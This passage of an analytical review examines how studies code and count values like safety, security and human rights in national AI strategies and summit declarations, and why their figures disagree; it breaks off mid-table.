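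Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name: the EU regulates a product that needs a certificate, the United States a system that engineers can improve, and China a part of social order. A coder who used a single "safety" category would record the three governments as agreeing.

The broad pattern is believable, but some of it comes from the kinds of document in the sample. The EU texts include the AI Act, a product law that protects "health, safety and fundamental rights" as a set, so "health" was likely to come first. The American texts include President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has repealed. Guo and Zhang's advance predictions were also only half right. They expected "fundamental rights" to be close to safety in the EU, "harm" and "bias" in the United States, and "society" in China, but none of these reached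 the top five.

The Chinese word *anquan* also complicates measurement because it covers both safety and security. Guo and Zhang find that it has more links to other terms than any other word in the Chinese texts, and part of that lead must come from its double meaning. In the EU texts, "security" is a separate term, and its links don't add to the total for "safety". Counts of "safety" in an English translation of a Chinese plan therefore depend partly on how the translator rendered *anquan*.

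### Codebooks with no place for safety

Some codebooks leave out safety. It is not among the 13 functions of the state that researchers found in strategies from 2017 to 2021, or the eight themes that Antoine and Chalmers scored.

Faveri and Bhasin's three safety codes are in separate parts of their codebook. "Ensure Safety and Security" is an approach under human-centred AI, "Safe and Responsible AI" is a principle under ethical use, and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks" is a principle under regulation. No broader code combines them, and no code covers catastrophic risk or loss of control. A government that promised to protect hospital computers from hackers and one that funded research on controlling advanced AI could both get a 1 for "Ensure Safety and Security". Adding up the three codes would not give a safety score, because they also cover security, responsibility and ethical risks.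 Measuring safety on its own would require going back to the passages that Faveri and Bhasin copied into their spreadsheet.

The dates explain much of this, since 51 of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 strategies are from 2022 or earlier, before the first summit. The two researchers list safety frameworks, access to computing power and national data infrastructure among the elements that future coders could add. A useful codebook would need a separate code for each of the four meanings of safety, a rule for passages that fit two, and a fifth code for sentences such as "AI must be safe", where no reader could tell which meaning the drafters intended.

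### Counting mentions of advanced AI

The closest thing to a published count of mentions of catastrophic or advanced AI in national documents is from Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*. They looked for the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, in official documents from the EU and 11 countries: Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The term appeared in none of the documents.

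Koundouri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may consider existing laws adequate or may be waiting until AGI arrives. A simpler explanation is that governments use other words. The Bletchley signatories, who include eight of the 11 countries, wrote about "frontier" AI and "highly capable general-purpose AI models" and warned that these could cause catastrophic harm, yet a count of "AGI" in that text would also be zero. Ideally, a researcher would search for terms such as "frontier", "catastrophic", "loss of control" and "superintelligence", and then read every match.

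The same researchers counted ten keywords as a share of all the words in each country's documents, with these results for "safe" and "risk":

| Country | "Safe" | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.681% | 0.885% |
| United Kingdom | 0.513% | 0.742% |
| United States | 0.301% | 0.516% |
| Israel | 0.215% | 0.674% |
| Canada | 0.200% | 0.529% |
| South Africa | 0.195% | 0.167% |
| China | 0.139% | 0.046% |
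| India | 0.111% | 0.236% |
| Norway | 0.057% | 0.053% |
| Japan | 0.035% | 0.230% |

Australia's share for "safe" is almost 20 times Japan's, but this does not show that Australia values safety more. Japan has a government AI safety institute, and part of Australia's lead may come from the name of one of its main policies, the AI Safety Guardrails. The types of document also vary, because Koundouri and colleagues examined laws and guidelines as well as strategies. For Canada, they discuss a strategy for the federal civil service, which Faveri and Bhasin would exclude because it does not cover the whole country.

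Some of the percentages also come from very few words. China's figures for the ten keywords are all 0, 0.046, 0.093 or 0.139%, which is what zero, one, two or three occurrences in a text of about 2,160 words would give. If so, China's score for "safe" comes from three occurrences, and a fourth would have raised it by a third. A search for "secure" also does not match "security", so if a translator rendered *anquan* as "security", neither search would have counted it. This may be why Koundouri and colleagues were surprised at how little interest "secure" attracted.

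### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have signed a joint text at each of the four global AI summits. These texts are easier to compare than national strategies because they are short, available in English and written for the same purpose.

| Summit | Who signed | What the signatories undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU. New Zealand joined in 2024 | To study frontier risks together, write policies based on risk, support a research network and meet again |
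| Seoul, May 2024 | China did not sign | To expand the network of AI safety institutes and make national rules work together |
| Paris, February 2025 | China signed. The United States and the United Kingdom did not | To make AI inclusive, trustworthy and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund | To continue cooperating, and to "take note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines |

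All four texts are voluntary. The Bletchley signatories came closest to a work plan by listing two tasks on frontier AI and setting a date for the next meeting, though each country could adapt its policies to its own circumstances and laws.

Seoul is harder to count than the others because it produced several texts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) covers the Seoul Declaration and a separate set of voluntary commitments by companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. The companies agreed to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks from their most advanced systems tolerable. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists a ministerial statement as well, with "safety, innovation and inclusivity" in its title. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments agreed in Seoul that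 their next step would be to define risk thresholds and decide how to respond when a system crosses one. That promise about safety is more exact than any in the Bletchley text, and a researcher who counted only the declaration could miss it.

At the Paris summit, safety became one subject among many, sharing one of five workstreams with trust and security. The other four covered public goods, the labour market, culture and global governance. Reuters quoted the statement's priorities, which include making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", with "safe" fifth of the seven adjectives.

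A government could refuse to sign the Paris statement without caring less about safety. The American government gave no immediate reason for refusing. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that discussions were ongoing, that Britain was joining other initiatives and would keep working with its partners, and that it would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government also objected that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, which is one of the four meanings of safety. Both governments later endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "safe".

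Word counts from the first and latest declarations show how much their vocabulary changed. The counts include every word in the body and headings that begins with the letters shown, but not words in the title, footnotes or list of signatories. Each half of a hyphenated word counts separately, so "pro-innovation" is a match.

| Words | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| safe… | 15 | 0 |
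| risk… | 18 | 0 |
| secur… | 1 | 4 |
| rights | 3 | 0 |
| democra… | 0 | 3 |
| growth, innovat… | 4 | 7 |

The Bletchley text is about 30% longer, but that explains very little of the change. Mentions of growth and innovation rose from under 4 to about 8 per thousand words.

The smaller counts can mislead without context. All three matches for democracy in the New Delhi declaration refer to spreading access to AI, as in "Democratizing AI Resources", not to elections or public debate. The only match for security in the Bletchley Declaration is "food security". Its three mentions of human rights appear in a sentence that welcomes existing work, a list of good uses for AI, and a list of issues to address. Neither group of signatories promised to do anything about democracy. China and Saudi Arabia signed both texts, and might not have done so if the texts had included such a promise.

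On safety, a close reading supports the word count. The word "safety" is gone from the New Delhi text, and so are misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" covers the security of AI systems, voluntary measures by industry and a shared collection of technical tools. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and never in the Bletchley text. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as heavy on investment and light on binding commitments. It counted 88 endorsements, four fewer than the official list.

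The declarations don't show that the signatories stopped caring about safety. Of the 29 original signatories at Bletchley, 27 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration (Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the official list). The later declaration had three times as many endorsers and could contain only what all of them would accept. Each summit also had a different host with its own interests. CERRE treats the summits' changing emphasis, from safety to action to impact, as yearly snapshots of what policymakers care about, but Britain chose safety, France chose action and India chose impact. We can't tell from the titles alone whether the values changed or only the host. Checking whether governments kept their summit promises would require evidence about compliance.

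### What international bodies treat as success

The researchers who modelled the topics of EU policies have since also studied texts from permanent international organisations. Their October 2026 paper, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, covers 13 documents published between 2018 and 2025. Eight are the EU documents from their 2025 study, and the others are from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. The paper does not cover the summit declarations, although three of the four date from that period.

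A legal researcher first coded six of the documents by hand and found 75 concepts, of which 18 appeared in all six. (The paper identifies the sixth document as a United Nations report in the text but as the Council of Europe's AI treaty in a table.) The team then ran BERTopic, the method from their earlier study, on each of the 13 documents. Two experts named the resulting topics, which gave 100 labels for the EU documents and 58 for the rest. These sets shared 26 labels, leaving 132 different ones. The final list has 157 concepts, so hand coding seems to have added only about 25 that BERTopic had not found.

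The team sorted the 157 concepts into ten themes and asked whether the documents expected single organisations, sectors and national governments, or international bodies to deal with each. The four values fall under different themes. Economic gains, such as investment, come under the benefits of AI. Democracy and human dignity come under shared harms, which the researchers think governments understand too poorly to leave to companies. Some rights, such as those of workers, come under mechanisms for governing society as a whole.

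Safety has no theme of its own. Its parts are spread across other themes, mostly those for single organisations. Robustness counts as a quality of the technology, and testing and risk management count as activities of an organisation. This suggests that international bodies expect companies to do much of the work on safety, under rules that others write.

The researchers describe the prevailing idea of success as "innovation-with-protections". International bodies expect AI to bring economic growth and help solve social problems as long as protections are in place. The EU's protections resemble existing health and safety rules for products, with fundamental rights added. Accountability was a central principle for the EU's expert advisers but is less common in the later EU documents, where compliance and enforcement take its place. The environment gets little attention in the recent EU texts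 and more in those of other bodies.

However, "success" is the researchers' term, and they counted a concept as part of it if the concept recurred and fitted a theme. The list therefore includes discrimination, as a risk to manage. The results show what the documents discuss but do not rank the values. Only one person did the hand coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The team also reused its EU documents, so its two reports of a shift from ethics to enforcement are the same finding.

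Their warning about shared vocabulary is better supported. They argue that different documents use "trustworthy" and "human-centric" for different commitments, and Guo and Zhang reached a similar conclusion about "safety" using another method and a mostly different set of texts.

### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 the British and American governments dropped "safety" from the names of their agencies that test advanced AI. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. If the new names reflect new priorities, the agencies' work should have changed too.

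Both governments announced new remits. British ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks that affect security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and to examine AI for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It was also given tasks that are not about safety in the ordinary sense, such as assessing foreign rivals' systems and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

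On one reading, the new names are accurate. The British government dropped the part of the old subject that was closest to human rights, and the American government added competitiveness. CERRE, whose study had support from Amazon, Microsoft and other member companies, takes this view of American federal policy generally. It finds that safety concerns "have been downgraded (to say the least)" because Washington sees them as a possible hindrance in the race with China. It also finds that the American government's concern for rights has moved from privacy and discrimination towards freedom of expression, a change that counting the word "rights" would not reveal.

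The other reading is that the agencies kept most of their work and changed the label. Cybersecurity and biotechnology worried the Bletchley signatories most in 2023, when the subject was generally called safety. Koundouri and colleagues record that the British institute has continued to test models before and after release. Its research agenda after the renaming still included how to keep control of AI systems. In the United States, White House guidance of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, under the heading of risk management. Several American states, including California and New York, have passed AI laws similar to the earlier federal approach.

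The second reading fits Britain better. Britain's new remit covers misuse, national security and loss of control, which are three of the four meanings of safety. It leaves out bias, which many people would consider a matter of fairness rather than safety. The American case is closer to a real change, because "innovation" is a different aim from safety and the new tasks serve that aim. Even so, much of the technical testing seems to have continued. A proper test would list every evaluation each agency published in the two years before and after the renaming, sort them by the four meanings, and compare staff and budgets for each meaning.

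The institutes' names also distort word counts. In a Canadian strategy, each mention of the Canadian AI Safety Institute adds to the score for safety, while in a British document, each mention of the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, adds to the score for security. Researchers who compare the two countries, or British documents from before and after February 2025, should remove the institutes' names before counting.

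## Why studies of the same documents disagree

In 2021, Bradley and colleagues reported that a majority of national AI strategies mentioned human rights. In 2026, Faveri and Bhasin found human rights in 23 of 74 strategies, or 31%. Similar gaps exist for other subjects.

| Subject | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Over 50% (Bradley and colleagues, any explicit mention) | 31% (Faveri and Bhasin, as a goal) |
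| Privacy | 91% (Fatima and colleagues, any discussion) | 41% (Bradley and colleagues, as a right) |
| Regulation | 100% (Fatima and colleagues, any discussion) | At most 39% (Faveri and Bhasin, as an approach focused on legislation) |
| Ethics | 92% (Faveri and Bhasin, a broad code that includes privacy and trust) | 53% (Fatima and colleagues, a narrow code) |
| National security | 45% (Azin and Zandhessami, as an objective) | 20% (Faveri and Bhasin, as a goal) |

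The privacy figures show most clearly how much the counting rule matters. Fatima and colleagues counted any discussion of privacy and found it in 31 of 34 plans that existed by January 2020. Bradley and colleagues read strategies adopted by March 2021, many of them from the same governments, but counted privacy as a right and listed it for 15 of 37 countries. They note that some drafters treated privacy as a principle without calling it a right.

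### Any mention or a stated goal

The two figures for human rights also come from different rules. Bradley and colleagues counted any explicit mention, while Faveri and Bhasin used a single code, which falls under the ambition to lead in AI. The table below applies several rules to passages that Bradley and colleagues quote.

| Passage | Phrase "human rights" | Any mention of rights | Goal of leading in AI | Principle |
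|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: AI should "respect human rights and democracy" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Norway: "lead the way in developing and using AI with respect for individual rights" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia: obligatory principles include "the protection of human rights and liberties" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Luxembourg: "we will decide what impact this technology will have on human rights" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
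| Czechia: a long-term objective of standards for "the protection of fundamental rights" | No | Yes | No | No |

All five passages mention rights, but only Norway's would get a 1 for the goal code, because its drafters happened to put rights and leadership in the same sentence. The Czech passage states an objective with a target date of 2035, but it has no obvious place among the codebook's goals because it isn't about leading in AI.

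A fair comparison with the 2021 review would use the number of strategies coded for human rights as a goal, a principle or both, but Faveri and Bhasin do not publish that number. Based on their other figures, it could be anywhere from 23, if every government that named the principle also named the goal, to all 74.

### Different countries and years

The two studies also cover different countries. The list of documents at the end of Bradley and colleagues' review names 37 countries, 21 (57%) of them European. Faveri and Bhasin's appendix lists 63 countries with a strategy available in English, 23 (37%) of them European. This matters because Bradley and colleagues found that the vast majority of countries that mentioned human rights were in Europe.

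The exact split is unpublished, but one that fits the description is 17 of the 21 European countries and 3 of the 16 others, which makes 20 of 37, or 54%. If governments in the 2026 list mentioned human rights at the same rates in each group, about 41% of them would do so. The change of countries alone would then account for 13 of the 23 percentage points between 54% and 31%, leaving 10 for the counting rule and everything else. This is only a rough guide because the split is invented.

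The difference in years covered could explain the whole gap only if the share of strategies with human rights as a goal had fallen from over half through 2020 to at most 13% afterward, which is unlikely. Of the 74 strategies, 35 date from 2020 or earlier. For a majority of those to have human rights as a goal, they would have to include at least 18 of the 23 strategies that do, leaving at most 5 among the 39 later ones.

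The researchers did not always read the same text, even for the 32 countries on both lists. For at least five of these countries (Canada, Egypt, Italy, Spain and Sweden), Faveri and Bhasin quote later documents than the 2021 review used. For Egypt, they quote a full strategy, while the 2021 reviewers read a short statement.

Bradley and colleagues list the documents, and Faveri and Bhasin give the count, but neither team identifies which strategies mention human rights. An outsider therefore cannot resolve the disagreement from what they published.

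### Strategies nobody read

Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies that were not in English. The share of all 85 strategies with human rights as a goal could therefore be between 27% (23 strategies, if none of the 11 has that goal) and 40% (34, if all of them do). The range is 13 points wide for every code because the 11 strategies are 13% of the 85.

A range of 13 points matters little for the largest findings, since support for research would stay between 84% and 96%. But national security would fall between 18% and 31%, which overlaps with the range for human rights. In the most extreme case, 26 strategies would have security as a goal and only 23 would have human rights, reversing the published order.

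Evidence from other studies can narrow the range. The 2026 appendix marks the strategies of Argentina, Colombia, Uruguay and Czechia as non-English. Bradley and colleagues praise the first three for stressing human rights, and Czechia's has an objective on fundamental rights. If these four are among the 11 and a coder accepted their passages as goals, the share would be at least 27 of 85, or 32%, which is above the published figure. So the language rule probably lowered the result for human rights. But the appendix doesn't identify the 11, and Argentina is missing from Bradley and colleagues' own list of documents, which weakens this inference.

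Other teams have read some of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin left out. Bradley and colleagues quote a translation of Colombia's. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, includes Ghana and Senegal, whose strategies Faveri and Bhasin could not obtain. It also includes Morocco, although Faveri and Bhasin list that country as still preparing a strategy and Digital Action found no relevant published policies there. The African study accepted policy frameworks as well as strategies and used documents available by mid-2026, so it may include texts that did not exist when the others looked or did not meet their criteria.

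Adding such documents can make topic modelling harder to use. The African study rejected the method because its texts were too few and too varied in genre, length and language.

### What translation changes

For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) used online tools to translate strategies from Cyprus, France, Italy and Latvia. In the Cypriot text, the tool translated "artificial intelligence" correctly but abbreviated it throughout as "TN", from the Greek term, instead of "AI". A researcher who counted the words around "AI" would have missed all those mentions.

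Two of the researchers read every translation for passages that were ambiguous, incomplete or incomprehensible, and found no other problem. Their check would miss a fluent sentence that named the wrong value. The Spanish *seguridad*, the German *Sicherheit* and the Chinese *anquan* can each mean safety or security, so a translator has to choose every time. Either choice reads well in English, but it determines which category the mention is counted in.

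Mistakes in value words can go unnoticed through several readings. The accepted manuscript of Bucher and colleagues' paper quotes a policy adviser describing a strategy's goals as "common good-oriented, value-based mis-anthropy". Misanthropy means hatred of people, so this is presumably a transcription or translation error.

English versions also use different terms for rights. In the passages that Bradley and colleagues quote, Czechia and Lithuania use "fundamental rights", the usual term in EU law, while Finland uses "fundamental and human rights". A search for "human rights" would find only the Finnish passage.

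### Which document counts as the strategy

For the United States, Bradley and colleagues used President Trump's executive order of February 2019. Even then, its status as a national strategy was unclear. The administration called its initiative one, but Congress later passed a resolution asking for a national strategy to be developed.

Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that the United States' place in their clusters depends on their choice of the 2025 Action Plan over the shorter, narrower legislative recommendations of March 2026. They don't publish a score for the recommendations, so a reader can't tell how far using them would move the country.

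Antoine and Chalmers see this as part of their argument, because governments write each document for a particular purpose at a particular moment. That is reasonable, but it means their clusters are better evidence of which documents are similar than of which governments are. They could measure the problem by scoring two documents from each country that has more than one and reporting how many countries change cluster.

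An older study describes the two largest AI powers very differently. *The quest for national AI success across the globe*, a version of Denford and colleagues' analysis of 34 countries, presents China as almost exclusively concerned with research and development, and the United States as building guardrails. Antoine and Chalmers put the United States in the growth-oriented cluster and China in one that combines economic and public-sector themes. The studies probably differ on the United States because Antoine and Chalmers used a newer document from a different administration. They may differ on China because research is not one of Antoine and Chalmers' eight themes.

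Some researchers analyse all of a country's documents instead of choosing among them. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, analysed 213 documents from 54 countries, about four per country, including reports by ministries and commissions. This captures more of what a government publishes, but it also makes each value more likely to be marked as present. If each document independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a value, the chance that a country is marked as mentioning it rises from 30% with one document to 76% with four (1 − 0.7⁴). The collection may also include recommendations that ministers never accepted.

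Studies can disagree about a country because they differ on whether a strategy must come from its government. In 2020, a coalition of Mexican companies, universities, public agencies and others published a National Agenda for Artificial Intelligence that discusses privacy, equality and freedom of expression at length. Bradley and colleagues did not count it as a strategy because the government had not published it. A researcher who did count it would record Mexico as putting rights first instead of as having no strategy.

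### Values that governments put in other documents

A government may leave a value out of its AI strategy because another document covers it. Faveri and Bhasin give the example of Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy, which covers the use and development of AI throughout. Canada's defence department also has an AI strategy, which their definition leaves out. Canada could therefore get a 0 for national security even though it has two defence documents that deal with AI.

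Governments often cover ethics in a separate document too, especially in Asia and Australia. Bradley and colleagues found that most governments in the Indo-Pacific acknowledged ethical problems in their strategies but left the detail to a working group or another document. India's drafters proposed new research centres to work out how to balance privacy and ethics with security.

Bradley and colleagues used separate ethics documents for Australia and Malta. Without those documents, their totals could fall from 15 countries to 13 for privacy, 13 to 11 for equality, and 4 to 2 for an effective remedy. Using the documents was sensible, since both strategies refer readers to them, but a researcher who follows such references should do so for every country and every value, including security.

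### Values that governments take for granted

Drafters may also leave out a value because they consider it settled. Bradley and colleagues' interviewees suggested that in some European countries human rights are the foundation of policy whether or not anyone writes them down.

Lithuania's strategy is some evidence for this. Its drafters describe the EU's ethics guidelines, which cover privacy, non-discrimination and redress, as the foundation for ethical principles in member states. They also propose an ethics committee to review the effects of AI on fundamental rights. Yet Lithuania does not appear in Bradley and colleagues' table of specific rights, because its drafters used the general term "fundamental rights" and referred to the EU guidelines instead of naming specific rights themselves.

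Without a reference like Lithuania's, the explanation is hard to test. Bradley and colleagues interpret some European silence as an assumption that rights are secure. For countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which Freedom House gave 17 points out of 100, they expect silence because the government gives rights a low priority. Both interpretations are plausible, but they rely on what the researchers already know about each country. If researchers need Freedom House's score to interpret a 0, the strategy itself has added no information.

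A safer rule is to record that a strategy doesn't mention a value, and note separately whether the drafters cite a law, treaty or guideline that covers it. This would distinguish Lithuania from a government that gives no sign of having considered rights. Bradley and colleagues also argue that drafters who take rights for granted should still write them down, partly because other governments use existing strategies as models.

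### Trends that come from the calendar

Studies can also disagree about whether a value is becoming more or less prominent. The table shows what Faveri and Bhasin's yearly counts would be for a code that appears in 31% of strategies every year.

| Year | Strategies | Expected number with the code | Effect of one strategy on that year's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 33 points |
| 2018 | 5 | 2 | 20 points |
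| 2019 | 18 | 6 | 6 points |
| 2020 | 9 | 3 | 11 points |
| 2021 | 11 | 3 | 9 points |
| 2022 | 5 | 2 | 20 points |
| 2023 | 6 | 2 | 17 points |
| 2024 | 12 | 4 | 8 points |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 20 points |

A reader of these counts would think interest in the subject rose sharply in 2019, fell by 2022 and rose again in 2024, although interest never changed. Yearly percentages would be no more reliable, because in six of the nine years a single strategy moves the share by more than 10 points.

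Even a comparison of the 35 earlier strategies with the 39 later ones can detect only large changes. If a code appears in about 31% of strategies, a difference between the two groups of less than about 21 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A rise from 20% to 41% would be just large enough to detect.

The governments that publish strategies also change from year to year. Publication peaked in 2019, the year of the EU's deadline for its members, and many of that year's strategies came from European countries, whereas the 2024 group includes Bangladesh, Jamaica, Nigeria and Zambia. A fall in references to human rights between the two years might therefore reflect only a change in which governments published. Comparing the same government's old and new strategies, such as Spain's from 2020 and 2024, would avoid this problem, but few governments have published two.

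### What a list of values leaves out

Bucher and colleagues make the more basic criticism that key terms and governance frameworks cannot explain how strategies make readers identify with a policy, feel that it is urgent and support change. They analysed 22 strategies (1,068 pages) from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020. They also interviewed three policy experts who had worked on strategies, and one of the researchers sat on three drafting committees over six months.

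Bucher and colleagues found three recurring narratives in national AI strategies. In the first, drafters attach social values to AI. Germany's drafters, for example, write that technology should serve human needs and that employers should consult workers. In the second, drafters connect AI with national identity and daily life, as when the Czech drafters note that the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in 1920. In the third, they pair hope with fear. Belgium's drafters promise that AI "can set us free", then warn that "we are at risk of falling behind". Bucher and colleagues call the combined effect "normative entrainment through affect", meaning that a text brings readers' feelings and thoughts into line with its values.

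A coder would give the same scores to two governments that list the same principles, even if only one of them gives readers the impression that speed comes first.

Bucher and colleagues add that drafters often present AI as an unavoidable change that countries must adapt to, which leaves less room for a democratic choice about whether to use it. A code for "democracy" would miss this, because it records what drafters write about democracy and not the choices they leave out.

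The interviews suggest that drafters use rhetoric deliberately. One adviser described the aim as "something like a political mandate for action". Another said that one country's president had imposed the rhetoric about fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution.

### What defenders of counting can answer

Bucher and colleagues also count words. They checked their reading with VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of sentences using a word list and a set of rules. They found mostly positive language, but most strategies also contained negative passages. Austria and Iceland had the largest negative shares, while Germany's text was unusually neutral. Iceland's strategy puts most of its warnings near the beginning, and Germany's puts them later. If software can find these patterns, the criticism applies more to what earlier researchers chose to count than to counting itself.

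Bucher and colleagues' counts rely on VADER, a word-list tool designed for social media, in which words such as "harm" and "violate" lower a sentence's score. Dutch drafters wrote that privacy can be violated if organisations process personal data improperly. Bucher and colleagues cite this as an example of a narrative of fear, but it could equally be a plain statement of a legal risk. The method may therefore make a government that takes threats to rights seriously look alarmist.

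Defenders can also point out that judging emotion takes more interpretation than finding a reference to human rights. Bucher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that readers from different cultures may respond differently. They checked their interpretations with policy experts but report no measure of agreement between coders. They did not study readers, so they can show that a passage seems designed to create urgency but not that it does. They studied only European strategies from before March 2020, so they can't say whether American or African drafters use the same methods.

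Their criticism is strongest against claims about priority. Counting still works well for simpler questions, such as how many governments name a right to redress, and close reading of 74 strategies would be slow and hard to repeat. Researchers could combine counting with close reading by adding codes for how drafters justify a value. One code could record whether a strategy treats trust as an end in itself or as a way to speed up adoption. Another could record whether the mention of trust comes with a warning about falling behind. Two people could apply these codes to the same passages and see how often they agree.

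### What a study needs to report

Readers could compare figures from different studies if researchers reported the following:

- The title, date and language of every document, and a list of those they looked for but couldn't read.
- Whether they count countries or documents, and how they treat updated strategies and companion texts on ethics or security.
- The rule for each code, with one passage that just qualifies and one that just fails. For human rights, this should include separate totals for goals, principles and any mention.
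- The lowest and highest share possible once the missing documents are included.
- The number of strategies behind any claim about change over time, and whether the same governments appear at both ends.
- How often coders agree on each code, or how often software mislabels it.
- The passages behind each 1, so that others can recode them under a different rule.

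## Statistical tests of whether stated values match later action

Complete reporting would make figures from different studies comparable, but it wouldn't show whether governments act on their stated values. In *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?*, Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing this statistically. They asked whether governments mean what their AI plans promise, and compared the 34 plans they had already coded with political and economic data on the countries that issued them.

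### Four types of signal

The researchers borrowed signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain how job applicants convey abilities that an employer can't observe directly. Here the government sends the signal, and citizens, foreign governments, research centres and bodies such as the OECD receive it. A signal can be deliberate or inadvertent, and true or false.

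| Type | Deliberate? | True? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Yes | Yes | The plan gives the budget for AI research |
| Inadvertent disclosure | No | Yes | The country's yearly number of AI publications, which anyone can look up |
| Opportunistic | Yes | No | The plan promises citizens a part in designing AI policy, in a country where they have little say in policy |
| Mixed | No, or unclear | No | The plan declares that AI systems use anonymised public data, but nothing else about the country suggests that they do |

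To judge whether a signal was true, the researchers needed information from outside the plans, so they collected 53 measures of each country and looked for ones that rose and fell together. Seventeen measures remained, in five groups they called conditions: democracy, effective government (such as independent courts and trust in politicians), orientation towards reform, political participation, and technical environment (conditions for technology firms and public support for research). None of the conditions is specific to AI.

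They compared these with five themes from the earlier coding: research, data, public services, ethics and governance. A plan scored higher on a theme if it mentioned more of that theme's subjects, so the scores, like Denford and colleagues' ratings, measure how broadly a plan covers a theme, not how much priority it gives it.

### How fuzzy sets work

The researchers compared the conditions with the themes using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a three-step method for finding combinations of conditions associated with an outcome.

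The first step is to turn every measure into a degree of membership in a set, from 0 to 1. A country that scores 8 or more out of 10 for democracy is fully in the set of democracies, and a country that scores 5 is halfway in.

The next step is to list the possible combinations. Five conditions, each present or absent, give 32. A country's membership in a combination is the lowest of its scores on the parts, and its score for the absence of a condition is 1 minus its score for the condition. The researcher then checks whether countries that belong to a combination also have the outcome. Here are three invented countries and the combination "democratic, with a weak technical environment":

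| Country | Democracy | Technical environment | Membership in the combination | Ethics | Lower of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Consistency is 1.1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.92, so countries in the combination nearly always stress ethics too. Coverage is 1.1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.73, so the combination accounts for about 73% of all the emphasis on ethics.

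In the last step, software drops the conditions that make no difference. What remains is a short list of "recipes" for the outcome.

### Whether democracies put ethics first

The main finding is that democracies are more likely than other countries to prioritise ethics and governance, especially democracies with a weaker technical base. The simple correlations give this little support. Democracy has a correlation of 0.205 with ethics and 0.213 with governance, but with 34 countries a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If democracy were unrelated to either subject, correlations this large would still occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

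A sample of 34 countries is too small to show whether stated values and later action are linked. For governance, the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative correlation (−0.14) to a fairly strong positive one (0.51).

Of the five conditions, effective government has the strongest correlation with coverage of governance (−0.308), stronger than democracy's. Countries with more trusted politicians and more independent courts tended to cover governance less in their plans. None of the 25 correlations between the five conditions and the five themes reaches 0.34, although chance alone would produce about one that large on average.

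Fatima and colleagues present the weak correlations as a reason to prefer analyzing combinations of conditions. Two conditions may matter only together, in which case neither will correlate strongly with the outcome by itself. Suppose governments stress ethics only when they are both democratic and technically weak. The technically strong democracies would then weaken the correlation between democracy and ethics, but analyzing the two conditions together could still reveal the relationship.

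This is a fair argument for trying the method, but it isn't evidence for the result, because weak correlations would also appear if there were no link. With 32 possible combinations and only 34 countries, some combinations will look good by luck, and the study doesn't check for this. One check would be to rerun the analysis a thousand times, each time randomly shuffling the ethics scores among the countries. If 200 of those runs produced combinations as good as the published ones, the published ones would be weak evidence of a link.

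The combinations of conditions linked to a strong emphasis on ethics have a consistency of 0.81 but a coverage of only 0.43, so they don't account for most of the emphasis on ethics. The study names nine democracies with weak technical environments that fit the pattern: Czechia, India, Italy, Lithuania, Mexico, New Zealand, Serbia, Spain and Uruguay. Another twelve countries had all five conditions, including democracy, but as a group did not show a strong emphasis on ethics. The twelve include Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark. Bradley and colleagues praised Denmark's ethical commitments above almost all others.

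The researchers suggest that technically weaker countries think about ethics early because they are building from scratch, while stronger ones find it hard to rebuild what they have. That may be right, but the study didn't test this explanation.

The evidence about authoritarian governments is even weaker. The researchers conclude that these governments avoid ethics and governance, but the combination of conditions linked to low ethics scores covers only Russia and the United Arab Emirates, and the one linked to low governance scores covers only the Emirates. When they scored all five themes together, every country except the Emirates, including China and Russia, fitted a combination linked to a high score.

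### An empty promise that counts as true

The study's test for truth has a more basic problem. The researchers sorted signals by asking whether the plan mentions a subject and whether the country's conditions support it:

| | Conditions support it | Conditions do not support it |
|---|---|---|
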